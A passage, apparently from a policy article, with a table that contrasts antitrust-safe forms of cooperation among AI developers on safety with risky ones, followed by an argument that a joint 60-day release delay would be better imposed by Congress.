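| Exchange technical findings, not business plans | FTC and Justice Department, for cyber threats (2014) | Swapping release dates |
| Leave each company to set its own timetable | Holland & Knight | A joint delay |
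| Define the project narrowly and check whom it excludes | Mondaq | Open-ended talks under the name of safety |
| Ask the Justice Department first | Several of the Chamber's experts | Starting without legal advice from the enforcer |
| Let the government mediate | Amodei | Private deals on pace |
| Balance the interests represented and allow appeals | Congress, for standards bodies (2004) | Rules that only the leaders control |
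| Fund research that adds little capability | Kapelko | Joint work that speeds up the race |

Incident reports, shared tests and embedded evaluators can have all of these features, but a joint 60-day wait can't, because its purpose is to stop each company from setting its own timetable. If Congress imposed the same wait on every developer above a certain level of capability, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves, and their customers would have no agreement to sue over.
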